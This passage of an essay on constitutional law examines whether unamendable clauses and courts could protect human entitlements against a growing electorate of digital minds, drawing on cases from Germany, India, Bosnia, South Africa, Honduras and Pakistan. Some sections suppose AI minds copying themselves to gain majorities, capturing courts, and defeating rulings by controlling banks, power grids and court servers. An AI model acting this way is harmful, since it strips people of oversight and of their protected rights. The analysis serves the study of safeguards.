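A narrower argument might succeed, based on Preuß's observation that naturalisation law deals with individual circumstances and cannot cope with a mass phenomenon. Preuß uses this point to argue for giving foreigners the vote without naturalising them, but judges could use it to restrain the legislature. They might accept a law that responds to people who already live in the country but annul one that lets a company create 200 million new citizens next year, because the second law would replace the people rather than add to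 it.

In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that an entrenched core forbids too large an increase in the electorate. After the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote in 1920, opponents in Maryland sued to have two women struck off Baltimore's voter register. They argued that adding so many voters without the consent of Maryland, which had not ratified the amendment, destroyed the state's autonomy as a political body. The Court replied that the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars racial discrimination in voting, was of the same character and had been in force for half a century.

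That precedent would help digital minds who sought the vote, because the amendment stood even though it roughly doubled the number of eligible voters. But Maryland's voters knew how many women were joining them, whereas an amendment that admitted digital minds without a cap would let whoever owned the hardware enlarge the electorate by creating more digital minds.

### Excluded residents and the appeal to dignity

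Bremen tried to get round the 1990 decisions by giving non-EU foreigners a vote in local elections. A parliamentary committee had collected the arguments for doing so in Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Bericht und Antrag des nichtständigen Ausschusses „Ausweitung des Wahlrechts“* (2013), which counts 50,084 residents of the city, about 9% of its population, who were not citizens of Germany or another EU state. One expert told the committee that the 1990 decisions were obsolete because EU citizens could now vote locally, so foreigners already shared in exercising German state authority. Another opposed separating the vote from nationality because voters need at least to be able to follow public debate.

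In January 2014 Bremen's constitutional court held that the federal decisions still applied and that the local vote for EU citizens was a narrow exception. Bäumler reports that the judges also asked whether human dignity requires the state to give a voice to people who live permanently under its authority. They avoided a full answer and again referred the matter to nationality law.

A digital mind that had worked in Germany for thirty years could raise the same question if it had dignity in the legal sense. The Federal Constitutional Court came closest to defining who has such dignity when it considered whether to ban a far-right party.

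### Dignity and descent: the NPD judgment

The Bundesrat asked the Bundesverfassungsgericht to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), which wanted to turn Germany into a state for an ethnically defined "people's community". In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), the court unanimously refused because the party had no realistic prospect of success. But it found the party's aims incompatible with human dignity and democracy.

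The rights and benefits the party wanted to reserve for ethnic Germans resemble a list of human entitlements. Its programme limited social solidarity and family support to Germans and would have let only Germans acquire German land. Its leaders did not regard naturalised citizens as Germans, and a deputy chairman told a journalist from an immigrant family that people like her would have to leave. The judges held that this programme would leave outsiders with practically no rights. They also held that excluding people from political decisions because of their ethnicity violates Article 20(2), the sentence about the people's authority that the court had relied on in 1990 to strike down voting rights for foreigners.

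If being human is a category of birth like ethnicity, constitutional provisions that reserved welfare, land and votes for humans would be at serious risk of being struck down. But the judges' definition of dignity supports the opposite conclusion. They called dignity egalitarian and based it "exclusively in the fact that a person belongs to the human race", so origin, skin colour, age and gender make no difference to it. Read literally, these words give dignity to every human and to nobody else, so a digital mind would have no dignity to violate. The distinction between humans and digital minds would then be the one distinction of birth that the principle depends on.

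The literal reading relies heavily on the word "exclusively", which the judges used to rule out distinctions among humans, not to compare humans with anything else. A few lines earlier, the Bundesverfassungsgericht bases dignity on a conception of humans as persons who can decide freely and "shape their destiny independently", which some digital minds might also be able to do. German law has good reason not to require this ability, because newborn babies and people in comas would then lose their dignity. But a court could keep the rule that all humans have dignity and add that other minds with this ability have it too.

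The case was also about the constitution's article on party bans, not Article 79(3). But both articles protect dignity and democracy, and the judges noted that Article 79(3) protects more, since it also covers the republic and the federal system. An amendment that ranked citizens by descent would therefore almost certainly be void.

That conclusion protects digital minds only after they become citizens, because the judges required equal opportunities to participate for "all citizens". If the Bundestag naturalised digital minds, giving them a lesser vote would closely resemble the NPD's treatment of naturalised Germans.

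A separate human vote would face a further obstacle in Germany. In the Hamburg case of 1990, the court held that the legislature may not freely transfer the power to legitimate state decisions from the whole people to a smaller group of citizens. Human citizens would be such a group if digital minds were also citizens. Defenders could answer that a human veto would supplement the vote of the whole people, not replace it, and that Germany already lets its states block federal laws through the Bundesrat. This answer is reasonable, but the comparison with the Bundesrat is imperfect because anyone can move to another state, whereas a digital mind cannot become human.

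The German cases would thus protect a human monopoly on the vote completely until the Bundestag naturalised digital minds, and hardly at all afterwards.

### The guaranteed payments of India's princes

An equality principle can also help end a privilege that a constitution expressly guarantees. When India became independent in 1947, more than 500 princes ruled their own states. They gave them up to India, and in return many received a tax-free annual payment called a privy purse. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the purses and charged them directly to public funds, so Parliament did not have to approve them each year.

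Indira Gandhi's government set out to abolish the purses in 1970. Its first amendment won 149 votes to 75 in the upper house, a fraction of a vote short of the two thirds it needed. The president then withdrew official recognition from all the princes, which would have stopped their payments, but the Supreme Court annulled the order in December. After the government's landslide in the 1971 election, Parliament passed the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which removed the guarantee from the constitution.

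Former rulers challenged the amendment in court. They argued that the purses were part of the bargain that had united India, and that breaking such a solemn promise damaged the constitution's basic structure. In *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993), the judges upheld the amendment. They reasoned that the constitution kept its identity without the purses, and that permanent payments and privileges would have been incompatible with republican government and the constitution's commitment to equality.

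The princes' payments are the closest case to an income that humans might negotiate in return for giving up political control. The princes had given something valuable in exchange, held a written guarantee and did not depend on an annual budget vote. These safeguards delayed abolition by about a year. They stopped the president from acting alone but could not stop a party with two thirds of the votes, and the basic structure doctrine gave that party an argument for abolition rather than preventing it.

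Humans would have a better case if their income met a need. The size of a purse reflected the revenue of a lost kingdom, and many of the recipients were rich. A minimum income for people who cannot earn a living serves equality in a way that a pension for maharajas does not, and India's constitution directs the state to provide public assistance in cases of unemployment, old age and sickness. A large human share above that minimum would look more like a purse, because the only reason to pay it would be that the recipients' ancestors had once been in charge.

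### India's quota for the poor

In *Janhit Abhiyan v. Union of India* (2022), the judges of India's Supreme Court divided over how much inequality the basic structure allows, a question the court had not had to answer about the privy purses. A constitutional amendment of 2019 had allowed the state to reserve up to 10% of public jobs and college places for "economically weaker sections". It excluded even poor members of the groups that already had quotas, namely the Scheduled Castes (formerly called untouchables), the Scheduled Tribes and the Other Backward Classes.

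Three of the five judges upheld the amendment. Justice Maheshwari reasoned that excluding those groups was necessary to the scheme because they already had a benefit and the new quota was for poor people who had none. The majority also reasoned that not every departure from equality damages the basic structure. Quoting a judge in an earlier case, they looked for a "shocking, unconscionable or unscrupulous travesty of the quintessence of equal justice".

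Justice Bhat dissented, joined by Chief Justice Lalit. Both accepted that the constitution could reserve places on grounds of poverty alone. They objected that the amendment offered help to the poor but excluded most of them because of their caste or tribe. Bhat cited a government commission's figures, which put about 317 million Indians below the poverty line, only about 55 million of them from groups that could use the quota. In Bhat's view, equality includes a rule against exclusion, and that rule is part of the basic structure.

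Under the majority's approach, a human income guarantee would probably survive if digital minds had a comparable guarantee, such as protected computing time. Without one, the majority's main reason for allowing the exclusion would not apply. The dissenters would probably ask why a digital mind that could not pay for its own hardware should be ineligible for a fund meant for those who cannot support themselves.

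Drafters could satisfy both groups of judges by opening the fund to everyone and basing each payment on need, which would still give humans more per head. They would also have to limit copies, but they could defend that limit without claiming that humans matter more.

Two of the judges in the majority, Trivedi and Pardiwala, also warned that quotas should not continue indefinitely. Judges who uphold a group's advantage may therefore still expect it to end, which an unamendable clause is meant to prevent.

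### Reserved offices in Bosnia

Bosnia and Herzegovina has the clearest example of political power reserved by descent, and an international court has condemned it. The constitution that ended the war in 1995 divides the three-member presidency among a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb, and reserves every seat in the upper house of parliament for the same three peoples. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either body. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

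On 22 December 2009 the court ruled in their favour, by 14 votes to 3 on the upper house and 16 to 1 on the presidency. It accepted that the rules had a legitimate purpose when the parties adopted them, because peace depended on the consent of the groups that had been fighting. But the war had ended 14 years earlier, and the judges thought power could be shared without completely excluding everyone else. They held that in a modern democracy nothing can justify a difference in treatment based decisively on ethnic origin.

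The judges condemned a total exclusion but did not hold that groups may never have special protection, so the ruling leaves room for some form of human veto. A constitution that gave humans and digital minds a chamber each, with every voter belonging to one or the other, would be easier to defend than one that barred digital minds from the only upper house. The purpose of the veto would also matter. It might be acceptable as a condition of a peaceful transition but harder to justify after fifty years without conflict.

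A later case tested whether ordinary voters could challenge the same arrangements. Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser in Sarajevo, complained that the mixture of ethnic and territorial rules had prevented him from voting for the candidates he preferred in 2022. A chamber of the court agreed with him in August 2023, by six votes to one. The government had the case referred to the Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, which declared the complaint inadmissible in June 2025 because Kovačević had not shown that the rules affected him directly enough to make him a victim. The 2023 decision therefore has no legal force, but the judgment for Sejdić and Finci still stands.

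Bosnia has not carried out that judgment. The Strasbourg court can find a violation but cannot annul a national constitution, and politicians from the three favoured groups would have to vote for any amendment. Humans who held reserved offices under a similar constitution might keep them for years after losing in court. But they would be relying on the state to disobey a judgment, which is risky for people who also need judges to protect them.

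Bosnia's constitution also has an eternity clause, but it did not help Sejdić and Finci. Article X forbids any amendment that reduces the rights guaranteed in the constitution, which include those in the European Convention. The reserved offices were part of the original constitution, so no amendment had reduced those rights. When a member of the presidency challenged the offices, the country's Constitutional Court declined in 2006 to review them because it did not regard the Convention as superior to the constitution.

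This distinction favours humans who act early, because an exception for humans in a constitution's original text would limit the equality principle beside it, while the same exception added by amendment would have to satisfy that principle. Even original text may not be completely safe, since Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted in 1953 that a provision of the Basic Law could in theory be void from the beginning if it violated basic justice to an intolerable degree. The court has never annulled a provision for that reason.

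### Persons, citizens and equals

A court asked to choose between the human clause and the principle of equality would first have to decide whether digital minds are legal persons. If they are not, they have no rights for the clause to violate, and the case ends unless a human objects on their behalf.

Whether an entrenched equality guarantee would protect human entitlements or strike them down may depend on the word it uses for those it covers. The German text of the Basic Law's guarantee covers all *Menschen* (human beings), although the usual English translation has "persons". India's guarantee protects "any person", and Indian law already treats companies and Hindu deities as persons for some purposes. An Indian court could therefore let a digital mind rely on the guarantee without deciding whether it was conscious. A German court would first have to read *Menschen* more broadly than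 its ordinary meaning, which excludes digital minds.

Persons are not necessarily citizens. India's Supreme Court held in 1963 that a company is not a citizen and so cannot claim the rights that the constitution gives only to citizens. Citizenship also decides who votes, and the German decisions of 1990 on this point strongly favour humans as long as the legislature does not change the nationality law.

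Foreigners can have a claim to income support even without a vote. In 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that cash benefits for asylum seekers were too low to meet the minimum that dignity requires, and that the state may not push benefits below that level to discourage immigration. If judges extended dignity to digital minds, those minds would be entitled to the same guarantee of a minimum, even as foreigners. Each might need very little, but the state would owe it to every copy. Humans would then have their minimum only as long as public funds could support all the digital minds as well.

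Even if digital minds were both persons and citizens, judges would have to decide whether they were comparable to humans for the purpose of the particular entitlement. Equality before the law requires the state to treat like cases alike, so a relevant difference can justify different treatment. Under Shulman and Bostrom's principle that it does not matter whether a mind runs on neurons or chips, judges could not rely on the difference in material, but they could still consider differences in what a mind needs or how quickly it can multiply.

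These differences justify some entitlements better than others. Humans need food, which supports a higher minimum income for them. Digital minds can copy themselves, which supports limiting votes for copies but not denying the vote to a mind that never copies itself. Neither difference explains why humans should own most of the land or receive a tenth of all wealth.

The protective reading is stronger under existing law, at least in Germany. The 1990 decisions, the words of the NPD judgment and the ordinary meaning of the text support it, while the egalitarian reading requires judges to extend principles that earlier judges applied only to humans. But the protective reading depends on digital minds not being part of the people, and a simple majority can admit them. If it did, the cases about ethnic Germans, princes and reserved offices would all count against a privilege based on birth.

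Humans could reduce this risk by entrenching the rule on who can become a citizen and by tying each entitlement to a need or danger that judges can examine. A clause that gave its reasons would be easier to defend against a discrimination claim, but opponents could argue that those reasons no longer applied. If medicine or cheap energy made human life cost as little as digital life, the case for a higher human income would disappear, and a court might decide that the entitlement should end too.

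## Who interprets and enforces the protected core

A court that can end an entitlement because the reasons for it no longer apply has more power over that entitlement than any electorate. Voters can override a ruling on an ordinary constitutional right by amending the constitution. Garlicki and Roznai point out that once judges can also annul amendments, judicial review can no longer be defended on the ground that the legislature keeps the "last word". Under an unamendable clause, people who want a different result have to persuade the judges or replace them.

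The clause's text limits judges only loosely. In *Eternity and the constitution*, a thesis on whether unamendable provisions are democratic, Suteu argues that these provisions mostly contain a society's basic value commitments, which courts can review only by "judicial ideology" and not by an objective standard. In 2004, for example, German judges disagreed about bugging homes even though they were all applying the same words on human dignity.

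### Why a copied majority would start with the court

Digital minds would reach a simple majority of the electorate about one doubling before they reached two thirds, and in some countries a simple majority is enough to take over the highest court. The US Congress sets the size of the Supreme Court by ordinary statute, and changed it several times before settling on nine justices in 1869. The president nominates justices and the Senate confirms them by simple majority, so a bloc that controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress could add ten justices in its first year.

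Courts are also small. Seven of thirteen judges established India's basic structure doctrine. In Germany, a panel of eight judges hears each constitutional case and a tie means the court finds no violation, so four sympathetic judges could save any amendment from annulment.

A friendly court would make the remaining steps easier. Without changing the protected text, it could rule that copies of a digital mind count as separate voters, that "income" in a human guarantee means income before tax, or that nobody has standing to sue. This is an inference about digital minds, but a human government in South Africa followed much the same plan.

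### How South Africa's government manufactured two thirds

The Cape Colony let men of any race vote if they met property and literacy tests. When it joined three other British colonies in 1910 to form the Union of South Africa, the new constitution, the South Africa Act, entrenched this franchise. Parliament could remove registered voters because of their race or colour only if both houses sat together and two thirds of their total membership agreed. *Transformation in the Judiciary*, a 2004 lecture at the University of the Free State, quotes this requirement. The same procedure protected the equality of English and Dutch, and the rule that laid down the procedure.

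In 1936 Parliament used this procedure to take Black voters off the common roll. One of them sued, and the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, ruled in 1937 that judges could not question how a sovereign parliament passed its laws.

The National Party came to power in 1948 on a programme of apartheid. It wanted to remove the Cape's Coloured voters from the common roll. "Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed descent, and *The Senate Farce*, a 1959 article, puts the number of these voters at about 40,000. A 1951 law moved them to a separate roll, where they would elect four white members of Parliament. The government lacked a two-thirds majority, so it relied on the 1937 ruling and passed the law by a simple majority in each house.

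On 20 March 1952 five appeal judges unanimously annulled the law and overruled the decision of 1937. Sachs (1973) calculates in *Justice in South Africa* that a vote on party lines might have gone three to two against the government. The government had also argued that Coloured voters would have more rights on the separate roll than before. Chief Justice Centlivres answered that the clause guaranteed defined rights and not their equivalent, since otherwise a robber could justify taking property by offering something of equal value. Humans could use the same answer if a digital majority took their land and offered them a generous pension for it.

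Parliament then passed a law making itself a court, the High Court of Parliament, with power to reverse the judges on constitutional questions. In August 1952 members of the governing party, sitting without the opposition, reversed the March ruling. In November the Appellate Division also annulled this law, again unanimously, because the new court was only the legislature. Van den Heever, the judge most critical of the government, had been a law adviser to an earlier Nationalist government.

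The National Party won more seats in 1953 but still fell short of a two-thirds majority. In 1955 a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, changed the two bodies that stood in the way, the court and the Senate. *Transformation in the Judiciary* describes enlarging the court as the first step in the plan. The government added five judges to the existing six and required all eleven to sit whenever someone challenged an Act of Parliament. The Senate Act then nearly doubled the size of the Senate and let the majority party in each province choose all of that province's elected senators.

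| | Before the Senate Act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Government seats in the lower house | 94 of 159 | 94 of 159 |
| Government seats in the Senate | 26 of 48 | 77 of 89 |
| Government seats in a joint sitting | 120 of 207 (58%) | 171 of 248 (69%) |
| Seats needed for two thirds | 138 | 166 |

In 1956 a joint sitting of Parliament validated the 1951 law and removed the protection of the Cape franchise from the constitution. The enlarged court upheld this by ten votes to one. The majority reasoned that the constitution let Parliament change the Senate by ordinary law, and that Parliament's motive was irrelevant. Justice Schreiner dissented, reasoning that a Senate created to defeat the clause was not the kind of house the clause required. The government twice passed over Schreiner for chief justice.

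The government did not need the new judges, because Centlivres and other judges who had sat in 1952 also voted with the majority. The judges' literal reading of the constitution helped the government more than its appointments did. The Senate Act would have been much more likely to be struck down under the Indian test, which considers an amendment's effect.

Devenish's *The South African Act Revisited* traces the failure to the drafting of the constitution. The drafters had protected the voters and the two-thirds rule, but not the Senate's membership. Natal had proposed entrenching each province's equal share of Senate seats, and the convention refused. Devenish argues that if it had agreed, nobody could have manipulated the Senate in 1955.

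South Africa's constitution protected the Cape franchise and the equality of the two official languages with the same amendment procedure. liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)* notes that English-speaking supporters of the opposition feared for their language if the protection of the franchise fell. A clause protecting humans could similarly gain digital minds as allies if it also protected something they valued, such as a ban on involuntary deletion. But the South African alliance did not save the Coloured voters' guarantee. The government of 1956 ended it and left the language guarantee in place, so English speakers lost nothing in law.

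### Packed chambers and copied voters

Packing a chamber and copying voters follow the same arithmetic. Other members held 87 seats in the joint sitting, so the government needed twice as many, 174, or 54 more than it had. It gained 51 and made up the difference by reducing the number of opposition senators, so it did not have to persuade any opponents.

The Senate Act was a public law that anyone could challenge before it was used, but under a rule of one vote per mind, an owner could add voters by buying hardware, and a court would have no statute to examine.

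The extra senators also had little reason to exist apart from their votes, so the purpose of the scheme was obvious. Copied minds, by contrast, might have jobs, friends and real interests in the result. A court using Schreiner's reasoning might be able to stop a million copies that someone made a week before a vote, but it would struggle to stop 200 million that companies had made to do accounting and that later voted the same way. Since the companies' motive was accounting, the court would have to object to the number of copies instead.

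### Changing the core without changing the text

Honduras had one of the strictest unamendable provisions in the world. Article 239 of its 1982 constitution barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. Any official who proposed changing this rule immediately lost office and was disqualified from public functions for ten years, according to the text reproduced by CESPAD (2026), a Honduran research centre. Article 374 prohibited amending the rule.

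In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, whose opponents accused him of trying to change the rule, and the Supreme Court said that the attempt justified his removal. On 22 April 2015 the five judges of the court's constitutional chamber unanimously abolished the rule themselves. A former president, Rafael Callejas, and 15 legislators, nearly all from the governing National Party according to the *Report on Term-Limits Part I*, had asked them to disapply it. According to the political scientist Marsteintredet, the petitioners argued that the rule violated rights protected by human rights treaties, including the rights to free speech, to a choice of candidates and to stand for office.

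I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* explains how the judges dealt with the eternity clause, Article 374. They first deprived Article 239 of effect, then reasoned that Article 374 did not apply because it had nothing left to protect. Portugal's politicians, by contrast, had ignored their eternity clause in order to change the provisions it protected. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, observes that the country went from some of the world's toughest presidential term limits to none.

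Four of the five judges held their seats because Congress had purged the chamber in late 2012, dismissing four members after they voted against a law on the police. Landau notes that Congress had no power to impeach them at the time. The sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández, ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

The Honduran ruling should worry anyone who wants to entrench a human privilege, because the judges overrode an unamendable text in the name of universal rights. Digital minds could make a similar argument, with more justice than an ambitious politician. No legislature voted on the change, so even requiring a separate human vote on amendments would not have stopped it.

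Hungary's government left the judges in place and reduced their powers. The Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in 2010 with 53% of the vote, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and wrote a new constitution. In December 2012 the court annulled a set of constitutional provisions because parliament had not properly made them part of the constitution. Parliament responded in March 2013 with an amendment that inserted many of them into the text and limited the court to checking whether future amendments followed the correct procedure. The court accepted the restriction. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) reports that some observers had hoped the judges would adopt a doctrine of unconstitutional amendments, to delay the government's takeover or at least expose it. Hungary had no eternity clause, and the court could not have enforced one once its review was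 limited to procedure.

Pakistan's recent history most closely resembles South Africa's. In July 2024 its Supreme Court ruled that the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan was entitled to a share of the seats reserved for women and minorities, which would have kept the governing coalition well below the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Officials did not hand over the seats. In October the coalition found enough other votes to pass the Twenty-sixth Amendment, with 225 in the lower house, one more than it needed. The amendment moved constitutional cases to special benches, selected by a commission with more politicians on it than before, and let a parliamentary committee choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges. The post had previously gone to the most senior judge, but the committee chose the third in line.

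In June 2025 one of the new benches reversed the ruling on reserved seats, and the coalition received enough of those seats for a two-thirds majority. It used that majority in November to pass the amendment that created a separate constitutional court. A bench formed under the first amendment was still hearing challenges to that amendment when the second removed such cases from the bench's jurisdiction. As in South Africa, the government changed the court before obtaining its supermajority, but in Pakistan the reorganised court also helped the government obtain it.

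### Judges who choose their successors

If judges choose their own successors, no legislature can pack the bench in this way. In India a group of senior judges, the collegium, effectively selects new members of the higher courts. The constitution only requires the president to consult judges before making these appointments, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that the judges' view must prevail.

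Parliament tried to end this arrangement in 2014. The Ninety-ninth Amendment, which passed without a vote against it in either house, created a commission of three judges, the law minister and two eminent persons. Any two members could block a candidate. On 16 October 2015 the court struck down the amendment by four votes to one. The majority held that the judges' primacy in appointments was essential to judicial independence, and so to the basic structure. In dissent, Justice Chelameswar criticised the collegium's secrecy and thought Parliament could change the method of appointment without destroying judicial independence.

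The best reason to distrust the ruling is that the judges were deciding a case about their own power. Still, the ruling gave India a court that no parliamentary majority can easily pack. Human judges who choose their own successors could hold out against a digital majority for generations. They could also become less and less like the society they judged, and digital minds would have no lawful way to correct this. If digital judges ever gained control of the collegium, the same doctrine would keep humans out.

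### What Germany wrote into its constitution in 2024

After events in Hungary and Poland, German politicians noticed that most of the rules on their constitutional court were in an ordinary statute. A simple majority could have added a third panel of judges and filled it with supporters. In December 2024 the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69 to move the main rules into the Basic Law, and the Bundesrat approved. The constitution now fixes the number of judges at 16, in two panels of eight, and gives each judge a single 12-year term, with retirement at 68. It also makes the court's decisions binding on all other authorities. If one chamber of parliament fails to elect a judge in time, the other can do so, which prevents a blocking minority from leaving seats empty indefinitely.

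The reform did not entrench the rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected. That rule is still in the statute, so a simple majority could lower the threshold. The statute also sets a minimum age of 40 for judges, which might exclude most digital minds for a long time unless it is changed. A two-thirds majority in both chambers can amend the provisions that the reform did entrench, unless the court holds that a particular change violates the rule of law, which Article 79(3) protects.

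Fixed terms would still slow a takeover. If vacancies were evenly spaced, each panel would lose one judge every 18 months, and a bloc that filled every vacancy would need about six years to win the four seats that guarantee a tie. Under the median forecasts in Caviola and Saad's survey, a digital population could grow from one million to two thirds of the electorate in less than half that time. Humans would then have a few years to bring their case before a court appointed under the old electorate.

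### Who should sit on the bench

A court of human judges would be the simplest choice for deciding disputes between humans and digital minds, because its procedures would be familiar and it would not divide along group lines. South Africa's record shows that such a court can protect people outside the judges' own group but tends to side with the government. An all-white court defended Coloured voters in 1952. But the same court later held unanimously that the government could impose "substantial inequality" when it divided land between racial groups, as part of what the court called a "colossal social experiment". Corder (2010), in *A Century Worth Celebrating*, concludes that the court increasingly sided with the government, especially against Black litigants, and treats the early 1950s as an exception.

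In 1994 only one of the 166 judges of South Africa's Supreme Court was Black, according to *Transformation in the Judiciary*. A bench drawn from one group loses trust. Budlender cites a 2005 survey of two thousand South Africans in which 51% thought that a judge's race influences decisions, with no difference between racial groups. Digital minds would presumably think the same of an all-human bench. Human judges would also struggle with technical questions, such as whether a merged mind had consented to the merger, and would have to rely on expert witnesses who might be digital.

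Belgium's Constitutional Court has six Dutch-speaking and six French-speaking judges. Two presidents, one from each group, alternate yearly, and the one presiding has a casting vote when the full court is tied. This works in Belgium partly because most cases do not set one language group against the other. In a dispute over human entitlements, the side that held the presidency would win, so each side would time its lawsuits for the years when it presided.

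Without a casting vote, the outcome of a tied case would depend on the rule for ties. Germany's rule would favour the digital majority that had passed the amendment. A constitution could instead require most of the judges to approve any amendment affecting humans before it takes effect, but this would give the human judges a veto. The law would also need to stop one digital judge from filling several seats with copies of itself. The main advantage of equal numbers over an all-human bench is that the court would have expertise from both sides.

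Cyprus tried to prevent tied votes on its Supreme Constitutional Court by giving it a neutral president. The court had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a presiding judge who could not be a citizen of Cyprus, Greece, Turkey or Britain. The first presiding judge was a German professor, Ernst Forsthoff. In April 1963 the court decided two cases about separate municipalities, and Forsthoff voted against the Greek Cypriot side in one and the Turkish Cypriot side in the other. This suggests he was neutral, though two cases are limited evidence. The court never functioned again after he resigned the next month, which shows why a design that depends on one trusted person needs a successor chosen in advance.

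Bosnia's Constitutional Court has six domestic judges and three foreign judges, whom the president of the European Court of Human Rights selects and who may not be citizens of Bosnia or its neighbours. In 2000 the court held by five votes to four that Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs must have equal status throughout the country. The three foreign judges and both Bosniak judges outvoted the two Croats and two Serbs, who would have won four to two without the foreign judges. The foreign judges prevented deadlock and brought expertise in human rights law, but many Serb politicians came to regard the court as foreign. Republika Srpska's assembly later declined to fill its two seats on the court, and both were empty by early 2024.

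The foreign judges in Cyprus and Bosnia came from countries with no direct part in the conflict. Humans and digital minds would find it harder to recruit a third party, since a judge from any country would still be human or digital. An uploaded human might understand both ways of living, but humans could suspect an upload of having changed sides. The treaty bots that Bostrom and Shulman propose for enforcing agreements might also serve as judges. A bot could read every document in a case without tiring. But few humans could inspect it themselves, so most would have to trust someone else's inspection, and anyone who broke into the system could alter it.

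The most workable arrangement is probably a bench split equally between the two sides, which would jointly choose a presiding judge for a long fixed term, as the parties to a commercial arbitration often choose a chair. Each side would reject the other's partisans. If they could not agree, the previous presiding judge could stay in office, so neither side would gain by refusing every candidate.

### When the losing side disobeys

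Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that courts have neither force nor will but "merely judgment". They depend on others to carry out their rulings, but they can make disobedience damaging for a government that wants its own acts to count as law.

South Africa's judges had this advantage in 1952. If the government had used a separate roll for Coloured voters in the 1953 election, the officials who prepared the roll would have risked court orders. The judges might even have annulled the election in the Cape, which would have cast doubt on the new Parliament and every law it passed. The government kept insisting that the rulings were wrong, but it held the election with Coloured voters on the common roll.

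Some governments have avoided complying with court rulings without openly defying them. Rulings of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal take effect when the government publishes them, and in March 2016 the government refused to publish one that went against it. In Pakistan, officials delayed complying with the reserved-seats ruling until a different bench reversed it.

Courts can punish individual officials instead of acting against institutions. In 2023 Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, signed a law that stopped the Constitutional Court's rulings from being applied there, although the international envoy who oversees Bosnia's peace agreement had annulled it. A state court convicted Dodik in February 2025 of defying the envoy, and he lost the presidency after his appeal failed in August. But the sanction depended on other officials to enforce it and on an envoy with foreign backing.

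Personal sanctions would be harder to apply to digital minds. A court could order the kind of pause Alexander and Simon describe, but someone with access to the machine would have to carry it out, and another copy might take over the same job within seconds. Fining the hardware's owner would often work better.

Money owed is easiest to collect when someone other than the debtor already holds it. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland a million euros a day for refusing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the fines from EU funds due to Poland. By the same principle, a human income would be safer if an independent fund owned the assets and paid people directly, rather than relying on a digital government to transfer the money each year.

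None of this helps much if the losing side runs the systems on which enforcement depends. Digital minds that operated the banks, the power grid and the police's communications could defeat a judgment without soldiers. They could leave a payment unsent, and if the court's files and website ran on their machines, they could keep the public from reading the ruling. Humans might therefore want to keep some of this infrastructure under their control, including paper copies of the register of entitlements and physical switches at data centres. The switches are the most doubtful safeguard, because turning off a data centre could also shut down the hospitals that relied on it, and whoever held the switches could threaten digital minds in disputes that no court had decided. Digital minds would have good reason to insist that any use of the switches require a court order.

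## Whether an unamendable core survives a new constitution

Courts, fines and switches protect humans only while the constitution that authorises them stays in force. An unamendable provision might not stop people from replacing the whole constitution. In 1776, Pennsylvanians replaced a charter that had guaranteed liberty of conscience "for ever".

Most defenders of unamendable provisions accept this, and their best argument depends on it. They argue that a parliament may not change the core because only the people may.

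### Constituent power from Sieyès to Roznai

In January 1789 the French clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès published the pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?*. It concerned an assembly in which clergy, nobles and commoners traditionally had one collective vote each. Sieyès wanted votes counted by head, and reckoned that there were fewer than 200,000 clergy and nobles in total and some 25 million commoners. He distinguished the nation's constituent power, which is the power to make the constitution, from constituted powers, such as a legislature, which have only the authority that a constitution gives them. In the passage that Roznai quotes, Sieyès writes that the nation "exists prior to everything" and that its will "is always legal", so no earlier rule can bind it.

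That origin is a problem for humans who want entrenched entitlements. Sieyès was attacking the nobility, a small group with hereditary privileges and a separate vote, and he argued that these privileges placed nobles outside the nation. A digital majority could make the same argument against a human chamber.

The French constitution of 1791 was an attempt to limit constituent power. It ruled out amendments for ten years, and after that three successive legislatures would have to approve a proposal before a special assembly could consider it. Antoine Barnave, a deputy, explained that a constitution could regulate partial changes but not its own total replacement, because that power belonged to the nation. In August 1792, less than a year after the constitution was adopted, an armed crowd overthrew the monarchy, and a newly elected convention then abolished it without following the amendment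 procedure.

In the 1920s, Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, distinguished a country's fundamental political decisions, which make up "the constitution", from mere "constitutional laws". He argued that an amendment could change constitutional laws, but only the people could turn a republic into a monarchy or abolish the right to vote.

The Turkish scholar Kemal Gözler considers this incompatible with the older, formal view that an amending body may change anything if it follows every written rule. Roznai reconciles the two by treating the amending body as the people's agent, bound by their instructions on both procedure and content. He calls the people's power "primary" and the amending body's power "secondary". In an image he borrows from the French jurist Jacques Baguenard, the primary power can put up a new building, while the secondary power can only alter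 the existing one.

The limit applies only to the agent. Roznai writes that unamendable provisions cannot restrain the primary power and instead "invite" it to return when people want to change what the provisions protect. On this theory, a human entitlement can last no longer than the constitution that contains it.

### The objection that the dead rule the living

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American envoy in Paris, wrote to James Madison that no generation has a right to bind the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in just under 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that time. Lawyers call this the "dead hand" objection. It is strongest against an unamendable clause, because even a nearly unanimous electorate cannot remove it by amendment.

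Roznai, in *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, replies that an unamendable clause binds the people's representatives, not the people. It reserves the deepest changes for the people as the primary constituent power. Roznai says only that this "mitigates" many of the objections to unamendability.

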